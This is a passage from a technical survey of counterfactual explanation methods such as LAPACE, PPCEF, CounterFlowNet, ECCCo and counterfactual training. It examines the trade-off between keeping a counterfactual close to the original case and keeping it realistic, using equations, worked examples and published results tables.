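*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAPACE, which follows a straight line through the latent space instead of searching it. LAPACE trains a VAE whose latent space has separate Gaussian clusters for each class. It labels the training cases with the explained model's predictions instead of the true outcomes, so the clusters describe the people whom the model approves or refuses. The centre of a cluster, its centroid, decodes to a typical member of the class.

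For a refused applicant, LAPACE draws a line from the applicant's code z_x to the centroid z_c of each approved cluster and decodes points along it:

$$z_\tau = (1 - \tau)\,z_x + \tau\, z_c, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The method then gets the model's predicted label for each decoded point, which makes it model-agnostic. The applicant can choose any approved point on the path. Jiang and colleagues evaluate three: the first approved point, the centroid at the end of the path, and the point halfway between them in latent space.

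In the three-feature example, suppose the required income is 0.2 and the centroid of the approved applicants has the code 1.0. The first approved point is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), at an L1 distance of 2.1 from the applicant. The middle point is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), at 3.3, and the centroid is (1, 1, 1), at 4.5. Each step along the path makes the profile more typical of approved applicants but harder to reach. The path starts from the reconstruction, not the applicant's record, so even the first approved point includes the reconstruction error.

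Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE on HELOC, wine quality, Adult and COMPAS, using five clusters per class. They used a random forest and a neural network for each dataset. For each of the eight combinations of dataset and model, they explained 100 refusals and repeated the test five times. The five baselines were the nearest real case, FACE, DiCE, RobXCE (which aims for counterfactuals that stay valid after the model is retrained) and DRCE (which picks several different real neighbours). Every method except DiCE always found a valid counterfactual.

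The nearest real case and DRCE had the lowest L1 distances overall, and the distance to LAPACE's first approved point was comparable. The centroids were about as far away as RobXCE's counterfactuals. LAPACE had the best average local outlier factor in all eight combinations. On HELOC and wine, the factor stayed close to 1 along the whole path, so the straight lines did not cross obvious gaps in the data. It often fell below 1 at the centroids, which means they lie in denser regions than the real cases around them.

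A score below 1 is not necessarily an advantage, because a centroid can be more typical than most real people. For any one dataset and model, every refused applicant gets the same five endpoints. Jiang and colleagues count this as perfect robustness to small changes in the input, but someone who falls short on one feature therefore receives the same final advice as someone who falls short on all of them. Unless the user adds constraints, that advice can include being a different age.

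LAPACE handles such constraints by adjusting the latent code until the decoded point satisfies them. This requires gradients of the decoder but not of the explained model. In a test on HELOC and wine with five random constraints per input, LAPACE found a path for every input with at least one valid point that met all five. Two path-based versions of FACE did so for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset and model.

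Jiang and colleagues also checked how well the VAE had learned the data. They trained one new classifier on real cases and another on cases generated by the VAE, with both sets labelled by the explained model, and tested the two classifiers on real cases. On HELOC and wine, which have only numerical features, the classifier trained on generated cases was less accurate by under 3 percentage points. The gap was 6 to 8 points on COMPAS and about 13 on Adult. They conclude that the VAE is less effective when the data have many categorical features, and say that other VAE-based methods share this weakness.

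None of the five baselines searches a latent space, so the results do not show whether the class-specific clusters improve on REVISE or C-CHVAE. *TABCF* (2024), which introduces a method with a transformer-based VAE, compares its method with both, and Furman and colleagues include C-CHVAE in their benchmark. Some methods train the explained model and the generator together to reduce the computation needed for the latent search. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that these methods are no longer model-agnostic and still depend on an uncertain decoder. They return to changing the original features directly.

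## Density models and generators that produce realistic counterfactuals

A latent-space search can return only what its decoder produces. Other methods use a generative model to score candidates or to propose them. A density model estimates how likely a candidate, such as an applicant's altered record, is among real cases. A separate search has to find the candidates, and it can include a proximity term. A generator produces records that resemble real ones, and the user checks which of them the explained model approves. A generator doesn't by default keep its output close to a particular person's record, so proximity has to come from how it was trained, from holding some features fixed, or from discarding distant records.

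### Scoring with a normalizing flow

PPCEF, which Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, introduced, keeps the density threshold of Artelt and Hammer but replaces their mixture of Gaussians. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions f₁, …, f_K that turns a simple random variable z, usually a standard Gaussian, into data. Each record x comes from exactly one z, so one can compute its density exactly:

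$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(z) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}} \right|$$

Here y is the class, and z_{k−1} is the input to step k. Each determinant measures how much a step stretches the space around the point, and stretching lowers the density. If x = 30 + 10z gives income in thousands of pounds, the density at £30,000 is the Gaussian's peak of 0.399 divided by 10. Real flows use nonlinear functions of many features, and training adjusts them to give the training cases a high density.

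PPCEF starts at the factual and takes gradient steps to reduce

$$d(x, x') + \lambda \Bigl[ \max\bigl(0.5 + \epsilon - f_{y'}(x'),\, 0\bigr) + \max\bigl(\delta - p(x' \mid y'),\, 0\bigr) \Bigr]$$

where f_{y′} is the model's probability for the desired class, ε is a small margin and δ is the median density of the training cases. Each term in the brackets falls to zero once the counterfactual meets its condition, after which only the distance matters. The search changes the original features directly, so it adds no reconstruction error. But it needs the explained model's gradients, which makes PPCEF unsuitable for an ordinary random forest.

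The table gives results for logistic regression on Law, a dataset about law students, and Digits, small images with 64 pixels.

| Data | Method | L1 | L2 | Above density threshold | Log-density | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Artelt and Hammer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| | Prototype method | 0.23 | 0.18 | 49% | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.35 | 39% | −0.29 | 1.30 |
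| | PPCEF | 0.37 | 0.23 | 100% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Digits | Artelt and Hammer | 3.30 | 2.43 | 4% | −54.7 | 1.69 |
| | Prototype method | 2.53 | 0.63 | 11% | −0.4 | 1.09 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 2.47 | 1.20 | 8% | −35.0 | 1.20 |
| | PPCEF | 8.27 | 1.33 | 100% | 44.4 | 1.12 |

PPCEF's L1 distance was 1.9 times the lowest in its group on Law and 3.3 times the lowest on Digits. On Law, its counterfactuals were still closer to the original inputs than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. Both methods always changed the decision, so the older method's search must have missed the minimum or minimised a different distance measure.

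The density columns favour PPCEF because they are computed from the flow it optimised. On the local outlier factor, which does not use the flow, PPCEF is only slightly better than the prototype method on Law and is worse on Digits. Artelt and Hammer's method also imposes a density limit, yet most of its counterfactuals fail the flow's threshold. One likely reason is that its mixture of Gaussians and the flow give different estimates of where the data are dense.

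Some of PPCEF's distance is unrelated to realism. When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced the validity term with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding higher confidence after the decision has changed, the L1 distance on Law rose from 0.37 to 0.97 and the log-density fell. Raising λ from 5 to 1,000 also increased the distance, from 0.29 to 0.38, although almost all the counterfactuals already met both conditions at λ = 5. A larger λ should not move the nearest point that meets both conditions, so the optimiser was probably overshooting it.

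### Sampling from an adversarial random forest

An adversarial random forest can both score and propose. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, use one for tables that mix numbers and categories. Training has three steps:

1. Generate crude synthetic records and train a random forest to tell them from real ones.
2. Generate better records by drawing each feature separately from the real cases in a leaf, and train a new forest on those.
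3. Repeat until the forest can no longer tell the two apart.

By then, the features are roughly independent within each leaf, so the density is a sum over the leaves l that contain x:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_{l:\, x \in X_l} \pi_l \prod_j \hat{p}_{l,j}(x_j)$$

The weight π_l is leaf l's share of the real cases, normalised over the trees, and p̂_{l,j} is the distribution of feature j within that leaf. To generate a record, the method picks a leaf l with probability π_l and draws each feature j from p̂_{l,j}.

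Suppose one leaf holds applicants aged 18 to 25 with up to six years of work experience, and another holds those aged 26 to 60 with three to forty years. Fixing the age at 22 leaves only the first leaf, so the sampler cannot propose more than six years of experience. A coarser forest with one leaf for ages 18 to 40 could combine an age of 22 with fifteen years of experience.

The forest includes the explained model's prediction as an extra feature, so a user can request records with a desired prediction. Since the forest only approximates the model, the method checks each proposal with the model and discards those that don't get that prediction. The method needs no gradients. For each proposal, it changes a few features, favouring those that most affect this person's prediction, and keeps the rest at their original values. This keeps proposals close to the original record, as does a final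 filter that retains only the Pareto front. A second version uses the forest's densities and generated feature values in MOC, which includes proximity as an objective throughout its search.

A filter cannot keep a nearby counterfactual that the sampler never proposed. If one proposal in 10,000 is as near as an applicant would like, a batch of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Dandl and colleagues note that data are often sparse near the decision boundary, where the nearest counterfactuals lie.

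They tested both versions on artificial data with 2 to 20 features, where knowing the true density let them avoid a circular evaluation. The median rank correlation with the true density was 0.84 for the forest's score and 0.69 for MOC's distance to the nearest case. Both versions produced more plausible counterfactuals on average than MOC and NICE, without large losses in proximity or sparsity. However, the stand-alone sampler did worse on both proximity and sparsity on one of the two-feature datasets.

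In one example, a model rates a Taiwanese coffee grown at 800 metres as bad. One counterfactual only raises the altitude, to 965 metres. Another moves production to Colombia at 1,735 metres and changes the variety from Typica to Caturra, the most common variety among the Colombian coffees in the data. That combination is realistic but far from the original. The second counterfactual also moves the harvest from 2014 to 2013, which no grower could do.

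### Learning from predictions alone

Samoilescu and colleagues trained a generator that returns a counterfactual in a single pass, without a new search for each person. An encoder compresses the person's record into a code. A network called the actor then takes this code, the current and desired predictions, and the allowed range of each feature, and outputs a new code, which a decoder turns into the counterfactual record.

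During training for classification, the reward is 1 if the explained model gives the desired prediction and 0 otherwise. This reward has no gradient, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it, and the actor follows the critic's gradient instead. The explained model therefore only has to return labels. The actor minimises

$$-Q(z') + \lambda_s \bigl[ L_1(x, x') + L_0(x, x') \bigr] + \lambda_c \lVert z' - E(x') \rVert_2^2$$

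where Q is the critic's predicted reward, z′ is the new code, x′ is the decoded record and E is the encoder. The middle term provides proximity, using L1 for numerical features and L0 for categorical ones. The last term encourages realism by penalising records that the encoder would map to a different code.

On the four datasets with numerical features, the generator's counterfactuals had an average L1 distance 30% to 52% shorter than that of the nearest real case. The advantage was less consistent for categorical features. On the Adult dataset, the generator changed 11% of them, compared with 20% for the nearest real case, but on the bank marketing data it changed 23%, compared with 22% for the nearest real case.

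Samoilescu and colleagues measured realism with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a whole set of counterfactuals with the training cases of the desired class (lower is better). For the positive class on Adult, the generator scored 0.043, the nearest real cases 0.013 and a random-search version of DiCE 0.148. On spam data, the nearest real cases scored worse than the generated ones, probably because they clustered near the decision boundary and so did not represent the class as a whole.

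On forest-cover data, a version without the autoencoder produced more distant counterfactuals, with an L1 distance of 0.57 instead of 0.32. This suggests that an autoencoder does not necessarily increase distance if training penalises the distance of the decoded record. But the version without it also gave proximity a smaller weight, 0.1 instead of 0.5, which may explain the difference.

### Changing one feature at a time

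*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) builds a counterfactual one feature at a time. At each step, a network either picks a feature and a new value for it or stops. It can change each feature only once, and the user can block impossible changes, such as a lower age, without retraining the network. The method needs the explained model's class probabilities but not its gradients.

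The reward for a finished counterfactual is a product of four parts:

$$R = R_v^{\lambda_v}\, R_d^{\lambda_d}\, R_p^{\lambda_p}\, R_s^{\lambda_s}$$

$$R_d = e^{-\lVert x' - x \rVert}, \qquad R_p = e^{-\max(\text{LOF} - 1,\, 0)}, \qquad R_s = e^{-\max(L_0 - 1,\, 0)}$$

R_v measures validity. It is 1 if the desired class leads the original class by a small margin, and it falls as the original class pulls ahead. The other parts reward proximity, a normal local outlier factor (LOF) and few changed features. (The paper writes R_p for a negated LOF, the form that some software returns.) Each exponent lies between 0 and 1, and a part with an exponent of 0 has no effect.

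Training aims to make the probability of generating a counterfactual proportional to its reward. For every sequence of steps from x to x′, it tries to satisfy

$$F(x) \prod_t P_F(\text{step } t) = R(x') \prod_t P_B(\text{step } t)$$

where F(x) is the total reward available from x, P_F is the network's probability for each step, and P_B is the probability of undoing that step when one reverses the changes in random order. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

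Suppose an applicant has only two possible counterfactuals, both with R_v = 1. The near one is at a distance of 0.2, changes one feature and has a LOF of 3. The realistic one is at 0.7, changes two features and has a LOF of 1. With λ_d = 1 and λ_s = 0.4, the plausibility exponent decides between them:

| λ_p | Reward, near | Reward, realistic | Chance of generating the near one |
|---|---|---|---|
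| 0 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 25% |

The preference switches at λ_p = 0.45. The logarithm of the reward is a weighted sum of penalties, so the candidate with the highest reward never lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front. Sampling can still return such a candidate, and how often it does depends on the "reward temperature", which the experiments set to 40. If this means raising the reward to the 40th power, as is common for such networks, the narrow preference in the middle row becomes odds of about 55 to 1.

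The next table compares CounterFlowNet with a version of DiCE that looks up real cases, the latent method C-CHVAE, and DiCoFlex, which generates counterfactuals with a normalizing flow. Each cell gives the L1 distance on numerical features, then the median log LOF, where 0 is normal.

| Data | DiCE | C-CHVAE | DiCoFlex | CounterFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.44 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.19 / 0.20 |
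| Bank marketing | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.73 / 0.15 | 0.89 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Credit card default | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.39 | 0.12 / 0.34 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.79 / 0.53 | 0.12 / 0.24 |
| Lending Club | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 1.06 / 0.05 | 0.56 / 0.21 |

CounterFlowNet had the shortest distance on all five datasets but never the best plausibility, and on two datasets it had the worst. The distance measure excludes categorical features, and CounterFlowNet often changed more of those than other methods did. On Give Me Some Credit, it changed 63% of them, compared with 4% for DiCE.

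The paper's own examples show that a moderate plausibility exponent can still produce implausible counterfactuals. One for Adult describes a man whose relationship status is "wife". Another, for Give Me Some Credit, turns a high-risk borrower into a low-risk one while increasing the number of late payments.

Raising λ_p on Adult improved the LOF and increased the distance, as expected from the example. Less obviously, raising λ_d also improved the LOF, but reduced diversity. The factual is a real case, so a small change to it often stays among real cases, at least when the LOF is computed against the whole training set rather than only the desired class.

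### Why pixel distance fails for images

Suppose a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, stands on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, while erasing it changes only 20. Erasing the stroke is therefore the smaller change under L0, L1 and L2, though a person would barely notice the move. Pixel distance also favours adversarial examples. Image methods usually measure proximity with other quantities, such as editable attributes, latent codes or a neural network's internal features.

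*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) generates counterfactuals by changing an image's attributes. It uses the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. For faces, the generator takes a photograph and a list of attributes such as hair colour, glasses and smile. An evolutionary search changes the list by δ to find the Pareto front of three objectives: the image's realism as scored by the discriminator, the effect on the explained model's output, and the intensity of the change, ‖δ‖₂. The search needs only the model's outputs and evaluates 5,000 candidates per image.

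In the face experiment, small changes with a large effect on the prediction were mostly implausible. Plausible counterfactuals that moved a man's photograph towards "woman" tended to add glasses or a smile, while those with the strongest effect added long blond hair. Most training images that combined these attributes showed women, so the search exploited a bias in the data. When the task was to turn a crab into pyjamas, no candidate was both clearly plausible and highly effective. These findings are only illustrative, because each of the six experiments explains a single image. The size of δ also depends on how the GAN scales its attributes, so one unit of "glasses" and one unit of "smile" may not change the image by the same visible amount.

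*Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) extends PPCEF's approach to images. Its method, PLACE, uses gradients to search an autoencoder's latent space. It penalises latent distance, low density under a flow, and LPIPS, a measure of the difference between two images' features inside a neural network. On MNIST, PLACE achieved a log-density of −121, compared with −136 for REVISE, but its L2 distance was 15% greater.

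On celebrity faces, REVISE had the highest log-density of the three methods tested (−1,909, compared with −1,951 for PLACE). But its Fréchet inception distance (FID) was 443, compared with 124 for PLACE, and its LPIPS was more than four times PLACE's. A latent code can therefore have a high density and still decode to an image that looks neither real nor similar to the original.

### Diffusion models

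A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

and a network learns to predict ε from x_t. The factor ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so later steps contain less of the image. To make a counterfactual, one adds noise up to a chosen step and then removes it while steering the result towards the desired class. The amount of noise affects proximity, since more noise erases more of the original and leaves more room for change.

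Steering usually relies on the explained model's gradient, but ordinary classifiers are unreliable on noisy images. DiME, an early diffusion method, avoids this by estimating a clean image at every step, which takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the diffusion network instead. One layer of the network predicts concepts that people can name, and the user switches them on or off. The method then combines two noise predictions, one made with the chosen concepts c′ and one without:

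$$\hat{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c') - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

A larger w steers the image more strongly towards the chosen concepts. To limit the change, the method multiplies two probability distributions, one that favours images with the desired prediction and one that favours images close to the original. A mask derived from gradients also confines the edits to relevant regions. Oueslati and colleagues report that on celebrity faces the method changes the prediction at least as often as methods with a separate classifier, and that its images look closer to the originals. But the method explains only the classifier inside its own generator, so a hospital could not use it to explain a diagnostic model it already has.

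### Flow matching from one class to another

CounterFlow, by Sevellec and colleagues, moves an image directly towards the desired class without first adding noise. (It is unrelated to CounterFlowNet.) For training, the method pairs each image x₀ with an image x₁ of the desired class and draws a straight line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁. A network v learns the direction of travel by minimising

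$$\lVert v(x_t, t, y_0, y_1) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

where y₀ and y₁ are the two classes. A second loss rewards steps that the explained model assigns to y₁. To explain a new image, the method starts at that image and follows v, using 40 steps in the tests. Training needs the explained model's gradients, but afterwards the method needs only its label for the starting image.

Within each training batch, CounterFlow pairs an image with the nearest one of the desired class in an autoencoder's latent space, so the network learns short moves between similar images. On CIFAR-10, every counterfactual received the desired label. Their FID was 62.5 to real images of the desired class and 117.0 to those of the original class. Random pairing raised these to 63.3 and 125.1, so nearest-image pairing mainly improved proximity. An older GAN method, C3LT, scored 115.0 and 153.4.

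Without the second loss, only 68.9% of the counterfactuals received the desired label. Raising the weight of this loss from 0.1 to 0.5 left validity at 100% but made the images less realistic, increasing their FID relative to the desired class to 74.0.

These two FIDs cannot both be arbitrarily small. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so for any pair of classes

$$\sqrt{\text{FID}(\text{original}, \text{counterfactuals})} + \sqrt{\text{FID}(\text{counterfactuals}, \text{desired})} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\text{FID}(\text{original}, \text{desired})}$$

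A set of counterfactuals that perfectly matched the desired class would be as far from the original class as the desired class is. FID compares whole sets, so it cannot measure whether a particular frog became a ship with the same colours and background, although the published examples often preserve these details.

### Rare groups and typical answers

A density threshold can exclude a real group just because it is small. Suppose 95% of approved applicants are employees and 5% are self-employed. On some scale, the approved self-employed applicants centre on 2 and the approved employees on 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model approves anyone at 1 or above, and a refused self-employed applicant is at 0.

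PPCEF would use the median density of the approved cases, 0.29, as its threshold. The density at 2 is only 0.02, so even the most typical approved self-employed applicant fails. The nearest profile that passes is at 11.3, among the employees, while the closest counterfactual is at 1. A more accurate density model would not help, because the group is rare. Lowering the threshold to 0.015 would allow a counterfactual at about 1.25, but because no single threshold is equally strict for both groups, it would also admit employees 2.5 standard deviations from their own average.

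Comparing self-employed applicants only with each other would remove the penalty for belonging to a small group. An adversarial random forest can do this with employment type held fixed, if the data include that variable and enough self-employed applicants. The local outlier factor also adjusts for sparse regions.

A method can also move people farther than its own standard of realism requires, towards the most typical members of the desired class. Suppose an applicant is at 0 and approved cases follow a Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. If realism means lying within two standard deviations of the mean, the nearest realistic profile is at 3. A threshold term like PPCEF's stops there. PLACE instead penalises the negative log-density, which keeps falling all the way to the mean. In this example, minimising

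$$|x'| + \mu\,\frac{(x' - 5)^2}{2}$$

gives x′ = 5 − 1/μ for μ of at least 0.2. With the weights that Lenkiewicz and colleagues used for faces and digits, 2 and 10, the result would be 4.5 and 4.9. Real latent spaces have many dimensions, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

CounterFlow's paths show similar extra movement. In most of the published examples, the prediction changes early, and the rest of the path makes the image a more convincing member of its new class. The intermediate images do not look degraded, so stopping at the first one that passes a plausibility threshold might give a closer counterfactual that is still realistic.

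## How the explained model and its retraining affect the trade-off

How much farther away a counterfactual must be to be realistic depends on the explained model as well as on the data and the search method. If the model's decision boundary passes close to real cases in directions where there are no data, some counterfactuals will be very near but unrealistic. The simplest example is the tilted boundary described earlier, which brings only the closest counterfactual nearer.

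Ordinary training can produce such a tilt. Suppose that all real cases lie on a flat subspace through the origin and a bank fits a linear model to them by gradient descent. Each step changes the weights by a combination of the training cases, so it only affects w∥, the part of the weights that lies along the subspace. The perpendicular part, w⊥, keeps its random starting value. The ratio between the two distances is then

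$$\frac{d_P}{d_C} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert w_\parallel \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\lVert w_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w_\parallel \rVert^2}}$$

If w⊥ ends up twice as long as w∥, the plausible counterfactual is 2.2 times as far away as the closest one. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, gradually removes w⊥ because no training case restores it. The ratio falls to 1, mainly because the closest counterfactual moves away from the applicant. The plausible counterfactual hardly moves, so an applicant who wants realistic advice gains almost nothing.

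### Distance to the boundary and support from the target class

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measured how much models of similar accuracy differ in their counterfactuals. They froze pretrained encoders, which turn an image or a text into a vector called an embedding, and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings. The data were synthetic shapes, handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays, film reviews (IMDb), and film posters with plot summaries (MM-IMDb).

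The same search starts from each embedding and takes gradient steps towards the class with the second-highest score. It must stay within a fixed distance of the starting point, and it stops when the label changes or it reaches the step limit. The success rate is the share of cases whose label changes.

Two quantities should predict the outcome. If g(z) is the gap between the scores of the top two classes at embedding z, and y′ is the runner-up, they are

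$$d_{\text{bd}}(z) = \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert \nabla g(z) \rVert}, \qquad r_k(z) = \text{distance from } z \text{ to its } k\text{-th nearest real case of class } y'$$

with k = 20 in most of the experiments. The first approximates the distance to the boundary, and the second is small when many real cases of the target class are nearby.

These quantities also bound the distance that realism adds. For a linear classifier, d_bd is the exact distance to the boundary between the two classes, so no counterfactual of class y′ can be nearer. Within the distance r₂₀ there are 20 real cases of that class. If the model classifies at least one of them correctly, and real cases count as plausible, then

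$$d_{\text{bd}} \;\le\; d_C \;\le\; d_P \;\le\; r_{20}$$

Realism can therefore add at most r₂₀ − d_bd to the distance in the embedding space. This inequality, which Gemou and colleagues do not state, explains why both quantities matter. A nearby boundary makes a counterfactual close, and nearby cases of the target class allow it to be realistic too.

For each dataset, the next table compares the two encoders whose classifiers had the most similar accuracy.

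| Data | Encoders | Gap in accuracy | Gap in success rate | Gap in average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.53 | 56.6 |
| IMDb | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.19 | 43.8 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.65 | 46.7 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.27 | 29.4 |
| MM-IMDb | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 6.3 |

On MNIST, the success rates differ by 65 percentage points, although the accuracies differ by only one point. Part of this gap may arise because the search radius was the same for every encoder, while embeddings from different encoders can have different scales. Doubling every embedding and halving the classifier's weights would leave all predictions unchanged but double the distance to the boundary. The gap in the number of steps isn't independent evidence, because a failed search counts as the maximum number of steps.

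A second experiment avoids the problem of scale by keeping the same encoder and retraining only the classifier from different random starting weights. With BERT on film reviews, the success rate varied by 33 points across classifiers, while accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. For one pair of image and text encoders on MM-IMDb, the success rate varied by 59 points and accuracy by two. With ViT on chest X-rays, the success rate varied by only six points. Changing the weight decay also shifted the average distance to the boundary, and classifiers with a larger distance had lower success rates at nearly the same accuracy.

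Gemou and colleagues then predicted success and distance for held-out cases. Distance to the boundary was a much better predictor than accuracy or prediction loss, and adding the support from the target class improved the predictions further. The pattern held for k from 5 to 50.

A high success rate means that small changes flip the label, which researchers who study adversarial examples consider a weakness. Gemou and colleagues therefore separated label changes that end near cases of the target class from those that end in sparse regions. Models with more successes overall also had more that ended near cases of the target class.

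They also used the two quantities to guide a search by adding a penalty on the distance to real cases of the target class. For one handwritten 8, the ordinary search failed to reach the class 3 and stopped at a distance of 11.32 from the nearest real 3. The guided search reached the class and stopped at a distance of 6.06. The guided search also rescaled the step size and the search radius, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement. All these results concern embeddings, and an embedding with the desired label need not correspond to any realistic image or text.

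### ECCCo and faithfulness to the model

If a model has near but unrealistic counterfactuals, an explanation method can avoid them by using a separate generative model. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* objects that this leaves the generative model to learn what is realistic. In the earlier digit example, the near-copy of the 9 and the recognisable 7 are both valid, so we can't use validity to tell which better represents what the classifier has learned.

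The paper calls a counterfactual faithful if it is typical of the desired class according to the explained model itself. To find out what the model considers typical, its method, ECCCo, uses the logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Writing h for the logit of the desired class y′, the energy of an input and the density that it implies are

$$E(x') = -h_{y'}(x'), \qquad p_\theta(x' \mid y') \propto e^{-E(x')}$$

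ECCCo starts at the factual and takes gradient steps to minimise

$$\ell(x') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, E(x') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual prediction loss and distance, and the third favours inputs to which the model gives a high logit. The last term, Ω, comes from conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into sets of labels with a known error rate. The method gives each held-out case with a known label a score, equal to 1 minus the model's probability for that label, and then finds the value q̂ that, say, 90% of these scores do not exceed. The prediction set for a new input contains every label for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most q̂.

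If q̂ is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 55% chance of approval gets both "approve" and "refuse", while one with an 80% chance gets only "approve". Ω is a smoothed version of the size of this set, so it pushes the counterfactual away from the ambiguous region near the boundary.

The energy term is a problem for ordinary classifiers because standard training depends only on the probabilities, which leaves the overall level of the logits largely undetermined. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, but the energies for the first class are −2 and −12. Two models could therefore give the same probabilities for every possible input and still have different energies, and so different "faithful" counterfactuals. A joint energy model reduces this problem because its training also lowers the energy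 of real cases and raises that of artificial ones.

The experiments compare ordinary neural networks with joint energy models. The table gives results for ensembles of five networks on California Housing. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches along the main directions of variation in the data. The researchers estimated unfaithfulness by generating inputs that are typical under the explained model and measuring the counterfactual's average distance to them. Implausibility is the counterfactual's average distance to real cases of the desired class.

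| Explained model | Method | L1 distance | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 1.05 | 1.16 | 4.06 | 100% |
| | REVISE | 5.42 | 0.61 | 3.98 | 74% |
| | ECCCo | 4.77 | 1.98 | 3.71 | 100% |
| | ECCCo+ | 4.22 | 1.25 | 3.92 | 97% |
| Joint energy | Wachter and colleagues | 1.23 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 100% |
| | REVISE | 5.29 | 0.63 | 1.42 | 62% |
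| | ECCCo | 2.28 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 100% |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.41 | 0.62 | 1.29 | 100% |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 4.5 times as far from the factual as those from Wachter and colleagues' method, and less realistic. For the joint energy ensemble, they were 1.9 times as far away but 30% closer to real cases of the desired class. The extra distance therefore made counterfactuals more realistic only when the model had learned something about realistic inputs. The pattern was the same on Give Me Some Credit (GMSC).

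REVISE, which searches the latent space of a separate autoencoder, scored almost the same on distance and implausibility for both ensembles. This supports the objection, because readers could not have told from those scores which ensemble had learned realistic inputs. This independence from the explained model may be an advantage for someone who only wants a realistic profile to aim for, though many of REVISE's counterfactuals did not receive the desired prediction.

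ECCCo's energy term matters far more than its conformal term. For the joint energy ensemble, removing the conformal term changed the L1 distance only from 2.28 to 2.25 and left implausibility at 0.71. Removing the energy term brought both figures close to those of Wachter and colleagues' method. On handwritten digits with an ordinary network, faithfulness barely improved (0.243 compared with 0.247), and implausibility was higher than for Wachter and colleagues' method.

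Every method in this comparison continued searching past the decision boundary until its gradients were close to zero, so even the shortest distances overstate the distance to the closest counterfactual. ECCCo can also overshoot because an ordinary classifier's logits can keep rising as an input moves away from the data.

### Training the model to have realistic counterfactuals

If realistic explanations require a model that has learned what is realistic, one can change the model instead of the explanation method. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning and use them as examples of what to avoid. Each round of training has three steps:

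1. Choose some training cases and a random target class for each.
2. Search for counterfactuals of the current model by gradient descent.
3. Update the model with the original training data, the counterfactuals, and intermediate points from the searches.

The loss to minimise in the third step is

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[E(x^+) - E(x'_{\text{CE}})\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell(x'_{\text{AE}}, y) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\bigl[E(x^+)^2 + E(x'_{\text{CE}})^2\bigr]$$

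where x⁺ is a real case of the target class and x′_CE is a finished counterfactual. The second term lowers the energy of the real case and raises that of the counterfactual, which makes unrealistic counterfactuals less attractive to the next search. Once the counterfactuals resemble real cases, the two effects cancel out.

The third term uses x′_AE, an intermediate point where each feature has changed by at most a small amount. This term trains the model to keep the original label at that point, as in standard adversarial training. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

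Altmeyer and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks on nine datasets and explaining them using ECCCo without its conformal term. The table shows how implausibility and L1 distance differed from those under ordinary training when all features could change. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

| Data | Change in implausibility | Change in L1 distance | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
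|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable clusters | −26% | +27% | 100% | 100% |
| Circles | −59% | −40% | 51% | 100% |
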